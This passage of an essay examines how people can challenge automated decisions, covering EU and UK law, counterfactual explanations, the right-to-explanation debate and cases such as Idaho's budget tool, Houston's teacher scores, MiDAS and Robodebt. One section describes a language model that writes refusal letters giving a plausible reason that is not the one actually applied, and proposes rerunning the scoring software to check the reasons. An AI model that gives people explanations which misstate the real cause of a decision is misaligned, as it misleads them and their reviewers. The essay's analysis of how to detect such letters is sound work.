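This is a real gain for OQ, because she can bring her challenge to the organisation that holds the data. But SCHUFA can only correct its own score, not lend her money, so she must still persuade a bank to look again. The ruling also leaves room for argument over how strongly a lender has to draw on a score for the ruling to apply. Ms Tramp's kiosk raises a similar question, because an official who nearly always follows the software's opinion has hardly any influence in practice, even if their influence is formally decisive.

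European lawmakers later addressed credit more directly, though they weakened the wording. The Commission's proposal for a new consumer credit directive gave borrowers a right to contest an automated assessment, but Svetlichnaya (2025) points out in *Approaches adopted to the “right to contest” AI decisions* that the final 2023 text changed this to a right to "request a review". On Sarra's view, a review that doesn't have to answer the borrower's arguments is less than contesting. The lender must at least tell people that it used automated processing, that they can have a human review, and how to contest the decision. The directive covers only consumers, so it would not help a self-employed electrician who wants a loan to buy a van for her business.

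Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to let organisations rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The member states agreed their position on the wider data protection package on 21 October 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes their GDPR amendments on research, pseudonymised data and breach notices, but does not cover Article 22. Negotiations will start only when the European Parliament has settled its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the existing Article 22 still applied in autumn 2026.

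One of the member states' changes could indirectly affect people who challenge automated decisions. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a briefing by a British law firm, organisations could treat requests for personal data as excessive if they can show an abusive intention, such as when one person sends a stream of near-identical requests only to cause harm. Someone gathering evidence for an appeal has no such aim, but the organisation whose decision they are challenging would be the first to judge their motives.

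### Other laws in late 2026

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now take most significant decisions by software alone, although strict limits remain where they use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. For every significant decision taken this way, they must tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards don't apply if a human had "meaningful" involvement, which raises the question from SCHUFA of when a decision that involves a human still counts as automated.

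Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems, including those for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits, to take a decision that seriously affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers decisions in which a human took part. *A Procedural Sedative* (Metikoš, 2025) counts the right to an explanation among the most important remedies people have for contesting AI. But Article 86 alone doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the decision, and Svetlichnaya notes that the Act never mentions a right to contest. Article 86 probably wouldn't apply to Elena either, because software that only applies a formula written by a person is generally not an AI system under the Act.

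Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some products (National Law Review, July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so an applicant could argue that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and an organisation could reply that the classification has no effect yet. An applicant would be unwise to rely on it before December 2027.

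Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, combined procedure with a substantive standard. After an adverse decision on matters such as a job or a loan, the organisation had to state its principal reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. It also had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and faced continuing pressure to rewrite it. The original text therefore shows how a legislature can combine the two elements, but it may not reflect what people in Colorado can now demand.

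For online platforms, the EU's Digital Services Act sets out a much more detailed procedure than any of these. A platform that removes a post must give the user specific reasons and disclose whether it used automation. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint, and it must restore the post if the post didn't break the law or the platform's terms. After that, the user can take the dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. The smallest platforms are exempt.

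The standard in this procedure is largely the platform's own rules. That would have been enough for Lance Brown Eyes, who was using his real name as Facebook's rule required. It offers less to the users in Vaccaro and colleagues' experiment who objected to the rules themselves. They could rely only on the Act's general duty on platforms to respect fundamental rights when applying their terms.

One person's rights can also prevent another from appealing. Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe’s Rules for Online Speech* describes a hypothetical post on the social network Bluesky with false information about the French politician Marine Le Pen. If she complains of defamation, the Digital Services Act governs the removal. If she instead complains that the post misuses her personal data, she can credibly argue that Bluesky should neither notify the user who wrote it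 nor allow an appeal. National courts are more likely to accept such arguments after *Russmedia*, a 2025 case in which the Court of Justice held a classified advertising site responsible under the GDPR for a user's advertisement.

### The reviewer as the weak point

All these laws except Article 86 rely at some stage on a person to review the case again. In a 2021 opinion on consumer credit, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises EU institutions on privacy, said that this person needs the authority and capability to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, including anything new from the applicant. The opinion gave no criteria for authority or capability, as Svetlichnaya observes, so a bank could appoint a reviewer who has full authority but never reverses a decision.

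It could also appoint someone who reverses the wrong cases. Let e be the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, r the chance that the reviewer reverses a wrong decision, and f the chance that the reviewer reverses a right one. Review reduces the total number of mistakes only if

e × r > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a bank employee checks 1,000 automated decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and reverses half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. She corrects 50 mistakes and makes 90 new ones, which leaves 140 wrong decisions instead of 100. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants' adjustments also made decisions worse on average. The participants changed an algorithm's advice less than they changed another person's, which would lower r.

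If the same employee handles only appeals, and half of the 100 people who appeal are right, she corrects 25 mistakes and makes 5 new ones, so the number of wrong decisions falls from 50 to 30. People who know their own circumstances have already sorted the cases for her, and many will have sent her information the software didn't have, like Ruth's receipt. Evidence that human supervisors make software less accurate is therefore a weaker objection to appeals than to general oversight. But it is just as strong an objection to appeals in which the reviewer gets the same file and score as before.

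Errors in review may also fall unevenly. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people deferred to an algorithm no more than to a human expert. But in the second, they were more likely to follow advice that matched group stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. If reviewers behave like this, an applicant from a stereotyped group is less likely to get a wrong refusal reversed than someone else with the same evidence, which is the kind of unequal treatment appeals are supposed to expose.

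The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find the pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. That is plausible, but trained officials may instead behave differently from the public, and nobody knows how long such alertness would last.

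Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that lawmakers should rely on human overseers at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the presence of a human makes it easier to defend flawed software while shifting blame to frontline staff. Before using an algorithm, Green argues, agencies should show that it is suitable, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and open both to public scrutiny.

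Green's argument is mainly about officials who supervise software as it runs, and appeals have the advantages already described, but the demand for evidence applies to them too. A bank could mix 40 old refusals that it knows were wrong into its reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they reverse. If they reverse 6, then r is about 0.15, and even Ruth, who has a good receipt and a manager with full power to help her, would have reason to ask for an outside review.

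## Reasons that a person can use to challenge a decision

An outside reviewer would begin by asking Ruth what she thinks the bank got wrong, and her answer depends on what the bank has told her about the refusal. If the bank gave her a causal explanation, she would learn that the unpaid debt in her file lowered her estimate from 93% to 86%. If it gave her a justifying reason, she would learn why that is a proper ground for refusing a loan, for instance that people who leave debts unpaid are less likely to repay new ones. In *Beyond Transparency*, a paper on governments' use of algorithms, Pamuk describes a justification as a defence of a result by some moral, political or legal standard, whereas a causal explanation only describes how the result came about.

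A challenge depends on both what caused the decision and what would justify it. If the bank told Ruth only that it refuses people who are unlikely to repay, she would agree with the policy and never learn that it had refused her over a debt she has already paid. If it told her only about the debt, she could send the receipt, but the receipt works as an objection only because she and the bank both accept that an unpaid debt is a good ground for refusal and a paid one is not.

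People don't always share a ground in this way. Suppose Ruth's file were accurate, and she had lost seven points because she had borrowed only once before. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, discusses a mortgage refused for a similar reason. The lender may value a long loan history because it shows responsible use of credit, or merely because it is associated with affluence. If Ruth's bank cares about responsible borrowing, she can show that she has paid her suppliers on time for ten years. If it is looking for affluent customers, that evidence won't help her, and she should object to the ground itself.

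Vredenburgh makes a similar point in *The Right to Explanation* about employers who check applicants' credit scores. They treat the score as a sign of trustworthiness, which it probably isn't. An applicant who learns only that the employer rejected her because of her score is unlikely to know that the employer was judging her trustworthiness, or that this use of the score was probably a mistake.

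When a bank's software learns from past loans, it may count a short loan history against people without anyone at the bank having decided that it should. Taylor compares asking an automated system for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. But people at the bank chose the data, the outcome to predict and the 90% threshold, and they may or may not be able to defend those choices. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju, 2023) calls for explanations of such choices, aimed at the people affected or their lawyers. Developers would have to explain, for example, why they picked a data source and what harm that choice might do.

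Pamuk also wants justifications to focus on the system, partly because the patterns a model finds may make no sense even to the people who run it. Governments would have to justify the system's aims, how well it achieves them, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. These justifications would help citizens argue about a public policy, but a bank could provide them and still leave the debt in Ruth's file.

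### What a counterfactual shows about each kind of fault

The bank could use counterfactual explanations to advise Ruth on her next application, and also to tell her what caused the refusal. They are easy to produce, because the bank doesn't need to examine the inner workings of its model. They are also easy to understand, since children learn between the ages of five and twelve to reason about what might have been. Huang and Grote nevertheless doubt that counterfactuals are a good basis for a challenge. They test counterfactuals against three kinds of fault, without claiming that the list is complete.

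Counterfactuals help most in challenges based on discrimination. Several employers rejected Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder, after personality tests. He needed to know whether a better test score would have got him an interview, because otherwise the test didn't cause the rejections and he had no case. He also had to show that his illness lowered his score and that it had little bearing on the job. He had some evidence that it didn't affect his work, because employers had not complained about his behaviour after his diagnosis. Another applicant with the same counterfactual might have no such evidence. A challenge needs less support when the law forbids the ground for rejection. If an applicant learns that she would have got an interview if she had been white, she knows that her race caused the rejection and that the law prohibits this.

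A counterfactual of this kind changes one fact and holds the others fixed, so it can miss indirect discrimination. If the software uses an applicant's postcode but not her race, and the city is segregated, changing only her race would not change the decision. She could ask about her postcode instead, but she would then need someone to show that it stands in for race. Huang and Grote also point out that software can discriminate against one person while performing equally well across groups, and that one person's counterfactual doesn't prove that the software harms her whole group.

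A model can also be accurate overall but wrong about a person who doesn't fit its usual pattern. In their example, a hospital's software predicts that a man called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. The pattern is sensible, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual shows him which pattern the software relied on, but he has to know about diet, iron and his own illness to see that the pattern fails in his case.

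Huang and Grote's example is more complicated than they acknowledge. Thalassaemia often causes anaemia, so Yaojun may well have a high risk of fatigue, though not because he is vegan. He can show that the reason for the prediction is wrong, but this doesn't show that his risk is low. That should be enough to get him a review, but the reviewer might then confirm the result for a better reason.

Huang and Grote think counterfactuals are least useful for challenging errors in data or calculation. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. Someone may have mistyped a figure, or the bank may have used old data or the wrong formula. If the bank told her that a ratio below a certain figure would have got her the mortgage, she could calculate that her correct ratio was already below it. But nothing ensures that the bank will give her that counterfactual.

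Ruth has the same problem. Suppose that any one of four changes would have got her the loan: $5,000 more income, a smaller loan, two more years in business, or no unpaid debt. If the bank picks one of the four at random, she has a one in four chance of hearing about the debt. If it shows her the file and asks her to check it, she will find the debt as long as she reads it. Huang and Grote recommend the second approach, which is simpler.

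Checking the file can reveal false entries but not a bad formula. The city refused Elena a heating allowance, and checking her file would only confirm that she had received two payments that month. A counterfactual would be more useful. If the city told her that she would have qualified with one payment that month instead of two, she would see that the software had considered only that month. She would still need the published rule, which uses a yearly average, to know that this was wrong.

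Ruth could not learn from any of these explanations that a 90% threshold is too strict or that the bank is predicting the wrong thing, because they describe what would happen if facts about the applicant were different and the system stayed the same. Pamuk objects that they therefore put the responsibility for a refusal on the person refused.

### How many combinations there are to test

An applicant who suspects discrimination may have to test several features together. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still have rejected a woman if she had been white or if she had been a man, but would have interviewed her if she had been a white man. An ordinary model can do this. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores 90 or more, and its software adds 3 points for being white and 3 for being a man. A Black woman with a score of 86 would reach 89 with either change and 92 with both,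 so testing race and sex separately wouldn't reveal the discrimination.

The number of tests grows quickly. If there are k yes-or-no features that the employer should not use, each of them can either stay as it is or change, which gives 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ᵏ versions of the application. One of these is the original, so the number left to test is

2ᵏ − 1

The table shows how much of this an applicant could cover with ten questions.

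| Features the employer should not use | Combinations to test | Share covered by ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | all |
| 5 | 31 | 32% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1% |

The problem is worse when features have more than two values. With five ethnic categories, two sexes and six age bands, there are 5 × 2 × 6 − 1 = 59 combinations from only three features.

Huang and Grote treat this growth as a problem because of the work it creates. It is a much bigger problem for the applicant than for the employer, whose software could probably score 1,023 versions of one application very quickly. The employer could then tell her which versions would have got her an interview. Deciding which features belong on the list, and finding other features that act as proxies for them, takes more work.

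As a shortcut, the employer could give the application every favoured value at once. If the software still rejected it, no smaller set of changes would have succeeded. But this works only if moving to a favoured value never lowers the score. In a model that favours young men and older women, for example, no single age is the favoured one. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) lists two assumptions that such explanations make: that the model is "monotonic" in this way, and that it stays the same over time.

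### Who chooses the explanation

A bank that wanted to avoid an argument would tell Ruth about only one of the four changes that would have got her the loan, the one to her income. The explanation would be true, but it would give her no reason to check her file. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term they take from the philosophers Sullivan and Kasirzadeh for picking, from several true counterfactuals, the one that suits the decision-maker.

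A bank can produce the same result unintentionally. Many methods look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, and some consider only features that people can change, so their explanations never include race. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer's software rejects Kenji but would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The method would select only the first fact, because the extra year counts as the smallest change. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should also be able to rely on the fact about his race. "Smallest" depends on a disputable measure of similarity, and the employer should not have used his race.

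Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would require the explanation that best helps people understand why the decision-maker decided as it did. Huang and Grote reply that this is still too narrow. Kenji's lack of experience may have been the main reason for his rejection, but if a different race would have changed the result, with everything else the same, that should be enough for a challenge.

A decision-maker who chooses which explanation to give gains some power, even if the choice is well meant. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan observe that a bank picking the most helpful explanation must judge what is best for the applicant, and can judge well only by prying further into her life. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency whose software tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as move house or get treatment for depression. The parents would know how to reach their goal, but they couldn't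 examine the reasoning behind the advice and would hardly dare to ignore it, so the agency would gain control over how they live.

Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own counterfactuals to the model. A job applicant could ask, for example, whether she would have got the interview with a higher test score or a different race. The decision-maker could then no longer choose what she learns, and she could draw on facts that only she knows about herself. The number has to be limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. Allowing fewer questions protects privacy better but makes the applicant less likely to find a fault in the decision.

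If she can ask only a few questions, she has to choose them well. She could test her most plausible suspicions first, or spread her questions across different kinds of features, such as her finances and her background. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with a headache who knows all her own habits but not which of them matter, and who needs a doctor who knows what to ask. They therefore want caseworkers to help people choose their questions, as Vredenburgh does, and suggest that decision-makers publish a summary of the features that matter most to the model on average.

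This seems a good proposal, with two additions. The bank should show Ruth her file before she starts, so that she doesn't waste questions on what it already contains. Someone independent should also be able to repeat her questions on the model that made the decision, because the answers come from the organisation she is challenging. One drawback, which Huang and Grote accept, is that people who understand a model can adjust their applications to suit it, and those who are already well off will find this easiest.

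### The dispute over a right to explanation

Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on people's interest in representing themselves to institutions that they can't avoid. Pasquale (2025), in *Data Access and AI Explainability*, makes the more practical argument that people need to be able to check for inaccurate, illegal or discriminatory uses of their data. An imaginary lender, for example, trains its software on 500 facts about each of 100,000 people, including the websites they visit, the food they buy, their music playlists and their arrests. When a new applicant's data show 50 visits to a newspaper's website in one day, the lender assumes that this is a browser fault and deletes the figure. Without a right to ask, she couldn't object to any of this, because she wouldn't know, for instance, that the lender had her playlists.

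Taylor accepts that explanations would be valuable, but argues that their value has to justify the burden on those who provide them. Complex models may not yield reliable explanations. People often want reasons, and it is doubtful whether software has any. A serious right to explanation would also require companies and public bodies to accept far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, similarly object that defenders of the right demand more justification for some automated decisions than for comparable decisions in science policy.

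The complaint about a double standard is easier to answer, because Vredenburgh's right covers opaque bureaucracies as well as software. She notes that British employers already have to give reasons for a dismissal if the employee asks. Some of the scrutiny is also older than it looks. Ruth could once have met a bank manager in person, asked why he was refusing her, and argued with him. An explanation may restore only part of what she lost when the bank replaced him.

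The burden is harder to dismiss. Vredenburgh argues that a simple explanation may leave out what matters, while a detailed one is useful only to experts. Writing a personal explanation for everyone would avoid both problems but cost too much. She would therefore require only a general description of the rules and the reasons for them, with free experts to help people use it. She cites an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Anyone with seasonal work could see from a description of that rule why the results would be wrong. Elena had the opposite problem, because her city should have averaged her income and didn't.

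A general description exposes a bad method but not a false entry like Ruth's. It is also hard to provide for the most complex models. Vredenburgh suggests that experts can build a simpler model that imitates the original and explain that instead. Pamuk replies that the simpler model does not copy the original exactly. The people who build it decide which parts to represent closely, and could use that freedom to hide something.

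According to Huang and Grote, a paper by Grote and Paulo argues that people need both statistical training and knowledge of the field to interpret explanations of algorithms correctly, and that most people lack these. Grote and Paulo would rely on independent institutions to establish that a system is safe, much as patients rely on the bodies that approve medicines. Their objection is strong in Yaojun's case but weak in Ruth's, because she needs no statistics to understand the words "unpaid debt: $2,000". An adviser could help people whose cases fall in between.

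Karlan and Kugelberg concede that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a right. Suppose that a bank refuses 100,000 people a year, 2,000 of them wrongly, and that its own checks catch all but 100 of these mistakes. Only one refusal in a thousand is a mistake that an explanation alone could reveal. If 5,000 people ask for an explanation, including all 100, and each explanation costs $20, the bank spends $100,000, or $1,000 for each mistake. That looks like a reasonable price to someone like Ruth, whose loan is worth $3,000 to her. The bank cannot offer explanations only to the 100, because nobody knows who they are. This argument for a right fails if explanations cost much more than $20, or if few of the 100 ask for one.

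Taylor would judge systems by their outcomes instead. On this view, consistently favouring the rich is enough to condemn a system, however it reaches its decisions. Like an audit, this approach can reveal harm to whole groups but would miss Ruth's refusal, and Taylor admits that it is unclear how well it can protect individuals' autonomy. Huang and Grote object that the critics' alternatives leave out the individual's agency altogether.

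Ruth needs less than much of this dispute suggests. Pasquale separates a right to see the data an organisation holds from a right to learn how it used them. Someone who shares all of Taylor's doubts about explaining complex models could still support Ruth's right to see her file.

### What European law requires

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, called CK in court papers, a contract worth €10 a month. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that the agency had neither provided this information nor properly explained why it couldn't. When CK tried to enforce that decision, another court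 asked the EU's Court of Justice what the agency had to do.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-203/22 that a credit agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) adds that the description must let people understand which of their personal data the agency used. The agency doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, which few people could read. The Court also suggested that it could be enough to give a counterfactual, telling someone how far different data would have changed the result. The agency can no longer withhold information just by calling it a trade secret. It must submit the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

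Under the ruling, CK should be able to find out which data produced a bad assessment despite her good score, and to challenge any that are false. She also needs a justification for the result, but the ruling only requires the agency to describe how it reached it. If the agency told her truthfully that people who move house often get lower assessments, it would not have to show that this is a fair reason to refuse someone a phone contract.

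Public bodies owe people something closer to a justification than a bare account of what caused a decision. EU institutions have to give reasons for their decisions, and *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on automation and EU law, explains that this duty exists so that people can challenge the decisions and courts can review them. A useful statement of reasons has to connect the facts of the case with the legal basis for the decision. If an EU institution rejected a company's grant application and wrote only that its software had ranked the application 212th, the company would know the cause, but to challenge the decision it would need to know which criteria the application failed and on what evidence.

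Officials can't supply this if they don't know why the software ranked the application so low. The article concludes that the duty to give reasons is a useful starting point for decisions that rely on AI but leaves several aspects unclear. It found that neither the data protection rules for EU institutions nor the AI Act, then still a draft, filled these gaps.

A decision that cites a law but no facts is as hard to challenge as one that cites a ranking but no criteria. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups and revoke the visas of students it flagged. Pamuk reports 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government first cited a 1952 immigration statute and later cited only a check of criminal records. It showed the students no evidence, so a student who had never posted support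 for a terrorist group could not tell what she had to disprove.

### Reasons written by a language model

Organisations can now use a language model, a program that generates text, to write their refusal letters. Suppose that Ruth's bank does this. Its scoring software refuses her because of the debt, and the language model receives her application and the result but not the software's calculation. It writes that her income is too irregular. This is a sensible reason to refuse a self-employed electrician, and it might justify the refusal if it were the real one. Ruth would spend ten hours collecting invoices, the reviewer would read them, and nobody would look at the debt.

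A letter like this fails the standard in CK's case because the bank did not apply the reason it gave. Readers would find this failure hard to spot. People who read about Kim's loan thought the bank had explained itself much better when they saw its reasons, though they could not check those reasons.

The bank can check whether a letter gives the true reason by changing that fact, running its software again and comparing the estimates. If Ruth's estimate stays at 86% with a steady income but rises to 93% without the debt, the letter gave the wrong reason. The bank could repeat this for a few hundred letters to work out how often they give the true cause. It should compare the estimates as well as the decisions, because if two facts were each enough to cause a refusal, removing one would not reverse the decision, even though both were real causes.

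The check is harder if the language model also makes the decision, because there is no separate calculation to compare with the letter. The model may also give different answers when it reads the same application twice, so the bank would have to run each version of the application many times. Suppose the model refuses Ruth's original application in 90 runs out of 100, a version with steady income in 88, and a version without the debt in 15. A letter that gave her income as the reason would be misleading.

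Loan officers also give reasons that are not their real ones, but it is fair to demand more of software because its decisions are easier to test. A bank can easily rerun its software's decision with one fact changed, while a loan officer cannot decide the same case afresh. A bank that lets a language model write its reasons should therefore have to run this check and publish the results.

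## What challenges have exposed, and who was able to bring them

A bank that reran its software to check its refusal letters would catch some false reasons before any customer complained. In the best-known disputes over automated decisions, the organisation had not adequately checked its system, and outsiders had to find the fault. These disputes partly support the exposure argument, which holds that challenges bring arbitrary decisions to light. Challenges exposed serious faults, but seldom when one person appealed alone.

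### Idaho's budget tool

Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities who could otherwise live in an institution. The money comes from Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Each year an assessor visits the participant, fills in a six-page form about feeding, mobility, nursing and other matters, and enters the answers into software that the state health department calls its budget tool. The tool starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one woman it started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, giving $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

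In July 2011 the department sent participants letters that cut their budgets. They could see the new figure and a copy of the form, but not why the figure had fallen. The department called its reasons trade secrets, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a summary by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented the participants. Participants sued in January 2012, and the court later allowed 16 people to act for everyone in the programme, about 3,600 people.

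*K.W. v. Armstrong* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) describes how the plaintiffs' lawyers found that the department had built the tool from the records of 3,512 people, but threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Many others had identity numbers that matched nobody, and one gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The software used only 733 records. The judge put the loss at 66% of the original sample, but that figure fits the records that remained after the first 1,300 were removed. The loss from the full 3,512 was 79%. Department staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, which would be 360 to 540 people, but the department had never checked the actual number.

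An ordinary appeal was unlikely to uncover any of this. A manager could raise a budget only if the participant's "health and safety" required it, a phrase nobody had defined, and people who lost were told only the outcome. The assessor copied scores by hand from many pages of a scoring booklet, and an error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants couldn't use the booklet at a hearing, because its publisher held the copyright and wanted it kept confidential.

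In March 2016 the judge held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits. He applied the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* and ordered the department to define "health and safety", give reasons, disclose the relevant parts of the booklet and test the tool. The department also had to make sure every participant had a competent helper before it confirmed a cut. The judge thought written standards would offset some of their cost by shortening hearings.

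The judge also ordered the department to pay $400,234 in legal fees for the first four years. That is more than 16 times the tool's starting figure in the woman's case, so nobody in her position could sensibly have paid for this investigation to correct one budget. Divided among 3,600 participants, the fees come to about $111 each.

Winning protected participants' budgets but did not give them a better tool for working out what they need. Under a settlement that the court approved in January 2017, the department aimed to replace the old tool within two years. It missed that target and then a court deadline of June 2022. The publisher of the new assessment it chose refused to let participants see the manual, and stopped working with Idaho when the judge ruled for the participants. U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025) records that there was still no new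 tool and holds the department in contempt, though the judge accepted that it had made serious efforts. In the meantime, according to Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, participants keep the highest budget they have had since July 2011.

### Houston's teacher scores

Houston's school district used software from a private company, SAS, to score teachers by how much their pupils' test results improved. The company compared the pupils' progress with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the difference is:

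index = difference from average progress / standard error

A teacher with an index below −2 received the lowest of five ratings. If her pupils fell 3 points short of average progress, a standard error of 1.49 would give her an index of −2.01, while a standard error of 1.51 would give her −1.99 and the next rating up. An expert for the teachers saw no meaningful difference between two such scores. But in 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing contracts, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

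Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them. *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017) reports that seven teachers and their union sued in May 2014. The resulting judgment, *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017), shows that the district could not have explained a score, because SAS kept its code secret from the district as well. The district never checked the results, and it conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not do so either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

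The district also admitted that mistakes could occur, but it would not promptly correct them. Changing one teacher's data meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everyone else's scores. A teacher could therefore be sure of her own score only if she could check all the others.

In May 2017 the judge let the teachers' procedural claim go forward because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He rejected their claim that the scores were an irrational way to judge teaching, since the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The lawsuit thus showed that nobody outside SAS could check the system, but it did not establish that any particular score was wrong. The case settled later that year. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement would in practice end dismissals based on the scores, because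 the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

### A secret score that stayed secret

Eric Loomis's challenge in Wisconsin was less successful. The judge who sentenced him had seen his risk score from COMPAS, the program Lazar discusses. Its maker also treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could check the facts about himself that went into the score, but not how the software weighed them. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court upheld his sentence. According to a footnote in the Houston judgment, the Wisconsin court held that using the score did not violate due process because the score was a "non-determinative factor". It required written warnings about the limits of such scores, but the method stayed secret.

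Houston's lawyers made much the same argument, that a hearing officer could give the teacher's score as much or as little weight as he liked. The judge didn't believe it, because the district had set targets for getting rid of teachers with low scores. So the two results depended largely on how much a score influenced the final decision, as in the SCHUFA case. Describing a score as one factor among several is therefore a convenient defence for organisations, because the person affected has to prove how heavily it counted, and a judge who has seen a risk score may not know how much it influenced him.

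### Michigan's fraud findings

In late 2013, Michigan began using a $47 million system called MiDAS to handle unemployment benefits. The state designed it to search people's records for discrepancies and decide, without human intervention, whether they had committed fraud. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016), a local television report, describes how MiDAS approved and paid benefits, then reversed its approvals and treated the recipients as frauds. The state seized wages and tax refunds from people it had wrongly accused. A second audit, covered in FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), criticised the agency for not explaining clearly enough why it was accusing people.

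Bridge Michigan reports that the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims, and Metro Times reports that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. If that rate is right, an official who read the files for ten randomly chosen fraud findings would have found about nine mistakes on average. A check like this could have exposed the fault in a morning, but the state had removed the people who would have done it.

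Lillian Scott's case shows what could happen to someone who challenged a finding alone. The agency demanded that she repay benefits and pay fraud penalties, and a state commission ruled that she had complained too late. The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed that ruling in *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity*, but the dispute went on to the state Supreme Court and back. When the Court of Appeals took it up again in *Scott v. Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity* (2023), more than nine years had passed since she last received benefits.

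Reporters, lawsuits and state auditors did more to expose the scale of the problem. The agency stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015, before either audit came out, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a federal settlement that made the change binding. A separate class action for compensation took much longer. The state Supreme Court limited the class to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). A court approved the $20 million settlement in January 2024 for about 3,000 people (Carr 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*),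 fewer than one in ten of the 40,000.

### Robodebt and its Royal Commission

Australia's Robodebt scheme, the welfare system that Vredenburgh cites, started in 2015 and affected many more people. The government compared the income welfare recipients reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the figures differed and the person didn't explain why, it spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost her job seemed to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing and properly claimed benefits. She received a demand for money she did not owe, and had to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

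Individual appeals did find the fault in this scheme. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, including the law professor Terry Carney, set aside debts because average income can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. But the tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level. The government accepted them in the individual cases and continued the scheme.

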